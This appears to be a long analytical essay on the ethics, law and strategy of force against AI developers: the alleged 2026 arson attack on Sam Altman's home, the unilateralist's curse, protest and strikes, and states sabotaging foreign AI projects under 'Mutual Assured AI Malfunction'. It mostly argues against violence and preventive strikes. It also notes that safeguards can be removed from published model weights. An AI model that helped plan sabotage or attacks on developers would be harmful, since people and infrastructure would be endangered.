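On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later a man threatened to burn down the company's headquarters, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who authorities say was carrying a document about the danger of AI and "our impending extinction". His alleged concern was therefore AI itself, and none of the reports mentions biological weapons.

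California prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender said the man had advocated peaceful measures against AI, had been in a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone. The San Francisco district attorney called it a targeted attack.

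At a hearing on 8 July, the defendant's lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The court heard that the diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which in California lets some defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing a judge would decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial, so the allegations were still unproven in July.

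Groups that want AI development stopped or slowed quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt and rejects all illegal protest, said the suspect had no role in the group, but he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous" enough that someone flagged it. Stop AI, which breaks the law by blocking entrances, has always had a policy of nonviolence and counts damage to property as violence. In 2025 a former leader of Stop AI disappeared after indicating he might turn violent, and another campaigner called the AI companies to warn them.

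If the charges are true, the attack went far beyond what a developer's liability could justify, and it endangered a guard who had no say in what OpenAI trains.

Violence also damages the cause it is meant to serve. It helps opponents present a whole movement as extremist and gives governments a reason to suppress peaceful dissent. After the Altman attack, the US attorney promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism. Violence may also push AI further into the hands of security agencies, which would make public oversight and cooperation between countries harder. The damage could be especially great in biosecurity, because inspectors need developers to tell them what they are training, where and with whom, and developers who fear arson have good reason to keep all of that secret.

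The evidence on whether violence helps movements succeed mostly favours nonviolence, though it has some large gaps. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. But those campaigns sought independence or a change of regime, and campaigns to regulate an industry may work differently. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined laboratory experiments in which people read news reports about protests, and found that nonviolent protest made readers more favourable to the cause while violent protest had no clear effect.

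One person who replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed studies of protest and estimated about an 80 per cent chance that violent protests don't work, but only a 40 per cent chance that they backfire. Another person objected that such studies miss intimidation, because a successful violent group can scare people into not calling it violent, and that few academics would want to publish a finding that violence works. These doubts weaken the practical argument against violence, but they don't reduce the harm it would do to people such as a guard at the gate.

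Some people blamed the attack on those who warn that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky answers that a movement's leaders should and do ask their followers to stay peaceful, but can't always succeed when some people are mentally ill. If any violent act discredited a warning, one disturbed person could end public discussion of a danger that may be real.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning people can cause harm if each of them is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. They have to decide whether to publish, which might help defenders or help someone build a weapon. Most of them think it too risky, but one disagrees and decides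 for everyone by mentioning the discovery at a conference.

Suppose that *n* people could each take some action that would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, and acts if he does. The chance that one of them correctly holds back is 1 − *p*. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

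1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten people decide independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly choosing to carry out a harmful act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty people it is 92 per cent. Far more private citizens than that could attack an AI company. If a million people could do it and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent.

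The formula assumes that one actor can intervene alone, that nobody can stop him, and that each actor relies on his own judgment without considering the others' conclusions. It also assumes that their errors are independent, which is often false. If ten governments all trust the same faulty intelligence report, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one acts falls towards 5 per cent. Asking for more opinions then also gives less protection, because they all rest on the same report.

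Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that the people involved could share their evidence and decide together. If they can't talk, each could reason that anyone who is the only one willing to act has probably overestimated the benefits, as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the value of what he bought. Or they could defer to the group or to an institution that decides for it.

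Requiring several of the ten actors to agree has a large effect. The table keeps the 5 per cent error rate from the example and adds a case in which the action would be right, but each actor has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising this.

| How many of the ten must agree | Chance that they take a harmful action | Chance that they take a beneficial action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
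| 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 | less than 0.001% | 5% |

The second column shows why law usually requires more than one person to agree before anyone uses force. The third shows that majority rule will nearly always fail to act on a real danger if only a minority of people can see it. If the opinions are independent, requiring a second or third one removes most of the risk of using force by mistake. It is also less likely than majority rule to prevent action against a real danger.

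The draft treaty wrongly makes it harder to authorize an inspection of a suspicious site than a strike on it. A short-notice inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block one. A protective action needs no prior vote, so a single member state may decide that the evidence is credible and strike. That state could therefore take a step that can't be reversed without the inspection that would reveal a mistake. It would be safer to make inspections easier to authorize than strikes. For instance, any two members might be able to demand an inspection, while a strike would require a larger majority.

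The unilateralist's curse affects governments as well as private attackers, and holding office doesn't make a president's guess about a foreign laboratory more reliable. A court, cabinet or parliament reduces the danger only if its members can examine the evidence and refuse to authorize an attack.

### When the law fails

The case so far depends on the law being able to act effectively and in time. A company rich enough to train the largest models can also afford lobbyists, and legislators may depend on it for jobs or tax revenue. Treaties take years to negotiate, but a developer can publish a model in an afternoon and can't recall it afterward.

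One person replying to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agrees with Yudkowsky that predictable force is better than vigilantism, but denies that this distinction is the same as the one between states and everyone else. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, it claimed legitimacy because it kept to rules that the king was breaking. States can also be capricious, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The writer expects that people without legal recourse will sometimes defend themselves, and that many of them will be deranged and argue badly.

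This is a good objection to the idea that state force is lawful just because a state uses it. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 is a mild example, because if the company's account is right, the order followed no fair and transparent procedure. A developer in that position can't predict what will trigger the next order, and so can't avoid it. By Yudkowsky's own test, such force loses much of the advantage he claims for law.

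This objection doesn't justify private violence, though. Parliament was an assembly that debated, claimed to speak for others and could be held to account by at least some of them, none of which is true of a person acting on a private grievance. Where courts and elections still work, campaigners who fail to pass one bill can also try another legislature, sue or wait for the next election. These options may all be too slow, and a model released in the meantime might do real harm. But an attacker who acts because the law is slow has to be right about the model, about the failure of every peaceful option and about the effects of his attack, with nobody in a position to correct him.

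### Disobedience, strikes and whistleblowing

Civil disobedience is an option between obeying a bad law and using violence. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change the law or government policy. People who practise it show respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls thought it was justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, after ordinary appeals had failed.

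A blockade at an AI company can meet this definition, but Rawls had persuasion in mind. Protesters who sit in a doorway for an hour to get the public's attention are appealing to others to decide. If they aim to keep the doors shut until the company gives up, they are trying to decide for everyone. The objection to acting alone then applies again, but less strongly, because a blockade is easy to reverse. If the protesters are wrong about the model, the company has lost some working hours and the police can clear the entrance.

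Protesters charged over blockades at OpenAI may want to argue necessity, a defence for people who break a law to prevent something worse. In California a defendant has to show, among other things, that he acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one he avoided, and believed on reasonable grounds that the act was necessary. The defence suits someone who breaks into a cabin for shelter during a blizzard. A danger that may arise in a year or two if somebody else misuses a model is much harder to present as an emergency, and a court can usually point to lobbying or a lawsuit as a legal alternative.

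In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court went further and ruled that necessity is never a defense for indirect civil disobedience, meaning the breach of a law that is not itself the target of the protest. The defendants had obstructed a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, over US policy in El Salvador. The court reasoned that such a protest is unlikely to end the harm and that people can always petition Congress. California's courts don't have to follow the ruling when they apply state law, but its reasoning weakens a necessity defense for anyone who blocks OpenAI's doors, since they object to AI and not to trespass law. One objection to the ruling is that a legal alternative that always exists on paper may have no real chance of working in time.

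Employees can put pressure on a developer by striking, without breaking into anything, and a small number of them could have a large effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. They also report that David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, would have trusted fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Yudkowsky is probably right that a company can replace any one researcher who resigns, but it would find it much harder to replace a hundred who stopped work together and demanded, for instance, an independent biosecurity review before the next training run.

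Workers outside the industry might achieve more. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose that anger over lost jobs could drive labour movements to demand a worldwide ban on advanced AI research. They present this as an alternative to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be harmed for such an uncertain benefit. They add that a small accident can look like a fixable glitch, while a very large one may come too late. Lost jobs are harder to explain away, and unions already know how to organise across borders.

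Sterri and Skjelbred's plan has an ethical problem of its own. If job losses come slowly, governments can make concessions and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Campaigners may therefore have to oppose measures that soften job losses, such as income support, or even speed up automation. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious", but think it less dubious than exploiting accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines. The plan might also require some campaigners to encourage automation while others organise against it, and it would probably collapse if the public found out.

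For biological weapons, the plan could make things worse. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that rapid unemployment, especially among highly educated people, might increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities. Those are the people a biologically capable model would help most. They also argue that a backlash wouldn't come too late, because AI companies need profitable products to attract investors, so mass automation should arrive before models can threaten humanity. This may hold for superintelligence, but a model could become useful to a would-be attacker long before it put many people out of work, and a university that trains a protein model on a research grant has no investors to satisfy. Ordinary union action that doesn't depend on making workers suffer first, such as refusing to work on a model without adequate safeguards, avoids most of these problems.

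Whistleblowing may suit the biological case best, because outsiders often can't tell what a developer has trained until it announces the result. A regulator can check an employee's report of a dangerous model before acting on it, so a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken attack. Article X of the draft treaty would require member states to prohibit retaliation, treat confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports as void, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections would cover only people who report breaches of the treaty or other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". A report that a company was training a small model that might help someone kill a million people would not clearly fit either description, so a treaty meant for biological risks would have to cover that case explicitly.

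## The case for states acting alone against a foreign developer

The treaty that MIRI drafted would let its members take protective actions against AI projects in countries that never signed it. Other writers expect governments to attack such projects out of fear, without any treaty. These writers are discussing superintelligence, but they make the most developed public case for a state acting alone against a foreign developer.

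### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons its rivals could not resist, and that if it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to try to disable the project before it succeeds, because either outcome would threaten their survival.

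Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would first spy on a rival's project. If alarmed, it could interfere secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally damage the facilities physically. Starting with the mildest measures would show the rival how seriously the government took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

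Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction deters attacks through the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM deters AI projects through the threat of sabotage before they are finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and think it can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They consider today's projects easy to disrupt because the leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground.

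Whether the threat deters a state depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose that finishing the project is worth *V* to it, that rivals would manage to stop the project with probability *q*, and that being sabotaged would cost it *C* more than giving up voluntarily. The state gains by going ahead if

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *C*.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research organisation, object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. This makes *C* in the formula close to zero, so even a 90 per cent chance of sabotage would not deter the state. If *V* is 100 and *q* is 90 per cent, stopping is the better choice only if *C* exceeds about 11. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face harsher measures each time it refused to negotiate. Both would raise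 *C*, though harsher measures would also raise the risk of war.

### When the developer endangers its own country too

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats biological terrorism as a matter for nonproliferation, which means keeping specialised chips and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and separates this from deterrence through MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reads MAIM as a way to reduce terrorism too, and slowing AI development might have that effect. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose sabotage as a response to a state's bid for dominance, and a company whose customers might include a terrorist is not making such a bid.

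Nonproliferation can conflict with MAIM, because it requires tight security to prevent the theft of dangerous models, while MAIM works best if rivals can observe and sabotage a project. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, goes further and lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might adopt. Weaker security would be a bad choice for a model with dangerous biological abilities, because thieves could exploit the same weaknesses as a foreign government.

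The developer's government would also have different motives in the two cases. A state that won a race to superintelligence might gain at its rivals' expense, so it would not want to stop. An epidemic would kill people in the developer's own country, and a government that understood this would have its own reasons to act. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks the leading AI states may share an interest in containing AI-powered biological engineering, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share one in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He is less sure that they could enforce any limits, because the same science has enormous benefits and forbidden work is hard to detect.

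A foreign government with evidence against a developer should normally begin by showing it to the developer's own government. This may fail because the two governments face different shares of the danger and the benefits. Suppose a US developer's model causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, spread evenly across the world's population. The United States, with about 4 per cent of that population, would suffer roughly 40 deaths while keeping much of the profit and tax revenue. A country of 10 million people would suffer about one. If the US government considered only its own citizens, it might therefore tolerate a model that did the world far more harm than good.

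This gives outsiders a strong reason to pressure the home government, but it doesn't show that they may attack the developer. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to the biological case when they write that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it might lose control of a superintelligence. But they justify sabotage mainly as self-defence against a rival that is "bidding for complete power". A government that regulates its biology laboratories badly is negligent, a different fault that foreigners may be able to remedy with money, expertise or trade pressure.

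### Detection, red lines and escalation

To use sabotage, a government would need to know which project to stop. Mazarr repeats the RAND group's doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that developers might spread training across many sites or conceal it, and that outsiders could misjudge even a project they could see. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer about huge data centres applies to the largest language models but not to biological design tools, which don't need such sites.

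The number of harmless projects makes the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government watches 200 foreign biology projects, of which two are dangerous. Its analysts correctly flag a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. On average, they will flag 1.8 dangerous projects and 9.9 harmless ones, so about 85 per cent of those flagged will be harmless. The list would help the government decide where to ask for inspections, but it would be a very poor basis for choosing targets.

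The government would also have to decide when a project had gone too far. AI abilities improve gradually, without a single unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, because a state can advance in steps so small that no one step seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires, among other things, a clearly communicated red line, and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

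Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, since under most projections it would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". States could clarify their red lines through talks, and the first mild acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

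The comparison with law is weaker than it looks because a court can settle what "reasonable" means in a contract when the parties disagree, but no court would do this in time for a government about to launch a missile. Ambiguity also causes less trouble when the forbidden act is obvious. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, but experts can disagree about whether a protein model has crossed from useful to dangerous. Any biological red line would therefore have to refer to something outsiders could check, such as publishing a model's parameters before an independent safety review.

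Escalation is the most serious worry. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that this could deter China from attempting sabotage. Mazarr thinks neither China nor the United States can credibly threaten AI sites in the other's territory, because hitting hundreds of them would require nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

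Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these complaints are about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack one another even if no one had written about MAIM. They argue that clear warnings and gradual steps should make that situation less dangerous. This is a fair reply if great powers are already heading for such a confrontation. It does not support extending the threat to biology, because no government is currently on the verge of bombing a foreign protein laboratory, and the threat would itself create most of the danger of war that it was supposed to manage.

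Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the whole argument. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay US development by at least six months, and if that happens, another 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

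0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. If each were 80 per cent, the result would be 51 per cent. The first step matters most for the biological case, because the next two depend on the fear of losing power to a rival. A foreign model that slightly raised everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic would give China much less reason to risk a war. Delaney treats whether MAIM would be good as a separate question, which he thinks depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

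### Reassurance instead of threats

A country whose AI projects frighten others can try to discourage an attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller divides the options into protecting the projects, threatening to punish an attacker, and reassuring potential attackers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, cooperate against the terrorist use of AI for biological weapons, and prepare their societies to recover from disasters. He expects AI to bring a long series of separate dangers, including an attempt to make a lethal pathogen, and the two countries could not prevent these by destroying each other's data centres.

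Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could believably reassure a rival that might otherwise start a preventive war, attacking because of a danger that may arise later. The United States might reduce this risk by committing never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could easily do so. Even an imperfect commitment might add enough confidence to keep the rival from war, because the rival may already doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would abuse it.

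Spending money to prove good intentions would not work well, because a rival could not tell whether the state paying was peaceful or aggressive. An aggressive state would pay even more than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war, since avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate everyone later. A country that broke a public promise would risk its reputation, but it might no longer care about that once it dominated the world. The next president also may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

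Patell and Guest are more hopeful about having a state put up something it gets back only by keeping its word. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used AI to subdue another country. Finding enough assets would be hard, because they would have to be worth more than world dominance. AI systems that refused to help anyone subdue another country would be a stronger guarantee. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and foreign governments would have trouble confirming that no secret model existed. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy and a commitment to national sovereignty in the documents that set out how a model should behave.

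A government with peaceful intentions can still host a careless developer. To reassure foreigners about biological risk, the developer would have to show that its safeguards and security work, perhaps by letting foreign experts test them. In one respect this is easier than reassuring them about a government's intentions, because the experts can examine protections that exist today instead of guessing how a country would behave with overwhelming power. But new managers could still break a developer's promise never to publish a model's parameters.

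Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of US state power. A foreign government may similarly mistake a private training run for a military one. Even if the company truthfully denied that the run was military, the foreign government might not believe it unless the company's own government opened the project to some outside check.

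### The law on force between states

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". The prohibition covers a missile strike on a privately owned data centre, because the strike also hits the territory of the country where the data centre stands. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Many governments look at its scale and effects, so an operation that started a fire would probably count as force. One that only spoiled a training run might not, but it could still break the rule against coercive interference in another state's affairs.

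Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could be unlawful before any state carried out an attack. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is also illegal. A government that announced it would bomb any laboratory training a certain kind of model would therefore need a legal basis for the bombing.

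Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". But Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack, even if it may later make one possible. A state that wanted to act first would have to rely on the disputed view that self-defence also covers an imminent attack. Lawyers call this pre-emptive or anticipatory self-defence and distinguish it from preventive force against a more distant danger.

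The usual test for anticipatory self-defence comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Because the steamboat was privately owned, the case resembles an attack on a private developer more than most wars do, but the *Caroline* was already helping an armed rebellion. A training run may last for months, which leaves time for deliberation, and it may never lead to the biological attack that outsiders fear.

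An advocate could reply that the last chance to prevent an attack may pass long before it happens. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British government, proposed in 2012 that states judge imminence partly by whether they will have another opportunity to act, and the government endorsed his approach in 2017. The time just before an open release would be such a last opportunity. But Bethlehem's other factors include the probability of an attack, and he was writing about armed groups that meant to carry one out. A biological attack is not yet imminent when a developer is about to release a model.

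The United States and some other governments hold that if an armed group attacks a state from abroad, that state may strike the group in its host country when the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this doctrine to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria from 2014. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to it, and its legal status remains uncertain. Even if the doctrine is valid, a host government's refusal to regulate a laboratory would not satisfy it, because the laboratory has not attacked anyone. The doctrine could apply to a terrorist group that had used a model and was about to release a pathogen, but the lawful target would then be the group rather than the model's developer.

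Countermeasures are a milder option. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state injured by another's breach of international law may suspend some of its own obligations, for example by withholding a trade benefit, to make the other comply. It must normally demand compliance first, its response must be proportionate, and it may not use force. Several governments believe that countermeasures can include cyber operations that do not amount to force.

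A state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach by another state, and international law does not usually attribute a company's conduct to its government. A state acting against a foreign developer would therefore have to show that the developer's government had itself failed in some duty, perhaps under a treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Another possible basis is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. A government might breach that duty if it received good evidence that a laboratory was about to publish a dangerous model and did nothing. It would have a much better defence if nobody had warned it.

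Finally, a state can plead necessity. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act, even against a country that has done nothing wrong, if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and after other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity.

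Britain's 1967 bombing of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* is probably the most favorable precedent for outsiders who want to destroy dangerous private property, but the ship lay outside any country's territory and was already leaking. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. It accepted that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but the harm from a biological model is neither. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so the plea might cover some limited, non-violent interference but not an air strike.

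### What happened after earlier strikes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that once it was running, an attack could spread radioactive material over the city. An advocate of intervention could similarly argue, shortly before a model's release, that the opportunity to act is closing. Despite Israel's argument, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

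Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a nuclear weapon without a determined programme to do so. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret one. The attack forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later they were close to a nuclear weapons capability. Many people regarded the attack as a success because Iraq never got a bomb, but it took the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to stop the programme.

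No one can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked its reactor, but the episode is a reason for caution about acting against AI developers. A foreign attack might turn a careless commercial project into a secret state one, with more money and less interest in safety. Syria is a better example for supporters of strikes. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, few governments complained, and Syria did not rebuild it. But the target was a single building that would have taken years to replace, and hardly any biological design tool depends on a building like that.

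The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel struck first, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. In its letter to the Security Council, the US government invoked collective self-defence with Israel, although its intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set Iran's programme back one or two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

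These strikes also damaged equipment and reduced what outsiders could see. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, yet they lost track of a stockpile they had measured for years. Outsiders have no comparable record of AI models, and a model file is far easier to hide than several hundred kilograms of uranium. A government considering a strike on a developer would have to include the loss of future information among the drawbacks.

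The war of 2026 also brought attacks on commercial data centres. In March, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks came during Iran's retaliation against Gulf states, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a dangerous training run. But they show that data centres are vulnerable and that striking one affects many people besides its owner, since businesses across the region lost computing services. Even in a lawful war, an attacker may not target civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. A centre that trains a drug-design model for a private company would not normally meet this test.

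### The ethics of preventive war

Some philosophers think the legal requirement that an attack be imminent is too strict. In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban argues that imminence matters largely because an attack about to happen is almost certain to happen, so a state would have much the same reason to defend itself against a more distant attack that was just as certain. But he doesn't conclude that states should have a general right to wage preventive war. Any country that built up its forces could look like a future threat to its neighbour. If both had a right to strike first, each would also have to fear that the other was about to use it, and wars would become far too common.

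Luban therefore allows only a narrow exception, for wars against what he calls rogue states. Such a state is militaristic, holds an ideology that favours violence, has a record of violence, and is building the capacity to carry out its aims. These features provide some of the evidence of intention that a weapons programme alone does not. A militaristic government that trained a model to design biological weapons might fit the description, but a Californian company or a Danish university that took too few precautions would not, even if its model were just as dangerous.

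In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane focus on who should decide whether to use such force. Starting from the human rights of everyone affected, they argue that a complete ban is too strict when people face a sudden danger of massive harm, but that letting each state judge its own case is reckless. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first present its evidence to the Security Council. Afterwards an impartial body would investigate, and if the evidence had been false or the force excessive, the state would face penalties such as paying compensation. Council members who had blocked an action that later proved justified would also be held accountable. If the Council could not agree, a coalition of democratic states could give permission, with the same accountability for the result.

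This suits the biological case better than Luban's exception, because the danger usually comes from negligence, and a negligent country need not be a rogue state. Penalties would also give a government a reason to check its intelligence before acting. The obvious weakness is that powerful states would have to agree to a system that could punish them. Another weakness, particular to AI, is that a strike that stopped a training run might destroy the data and the unfinished model, so investigators could never find out whether the model would have been dangerous. They could judge only whether the government had been reasonable to think so.

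Buchanan and Keohane's plan would also exclude the covert steps of MAIM. A government can't present its case for secret sabotage to the Security Council without revealing the operation, and if it never admits the attack, nobody can hold it accountable for a mistake.

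## The case against intervening at the training stage

Even a lawful and peaceful order to stop a training run may come at the wrong stage. Before a trained model contributes to a death, someone who wants to kill people has to gain access to the model, get real help from it, obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. Each step is a chance to stop them. Critics of early intervention prefer these later chances, because by then there may be evidence of bad intent, and intervening does less harm to honest researchers.

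RAND researchers proposed such a plan in August 2026. According to Axios's summary, its nine measures would keep dangerous information from the wrong people, make materials harder to get, monitor for signs of misuse and deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, who led the work, wants the measures to reinforce one another, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's safeguards stop nine in ten attempts to misuse its model, and that DNA suppliers catch four in five of the rest. If the two controls fail independently, only one attempt in 50 gets past both. That assumption is optimistic, because someone skilled enough to get past the first control is more likely to get past the second. Still, a government that improved either control would reduce the danger without stopping anyone's research.

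If the developer publishes the model's parameters, users can remove the safeguards, which are the first control. One attempt in five then gets through, ten times as many as before. Relying on later controls is therefore much safer with a model that stays on its developer's servers than with one that anybody can download.

### The same abilities in medicine

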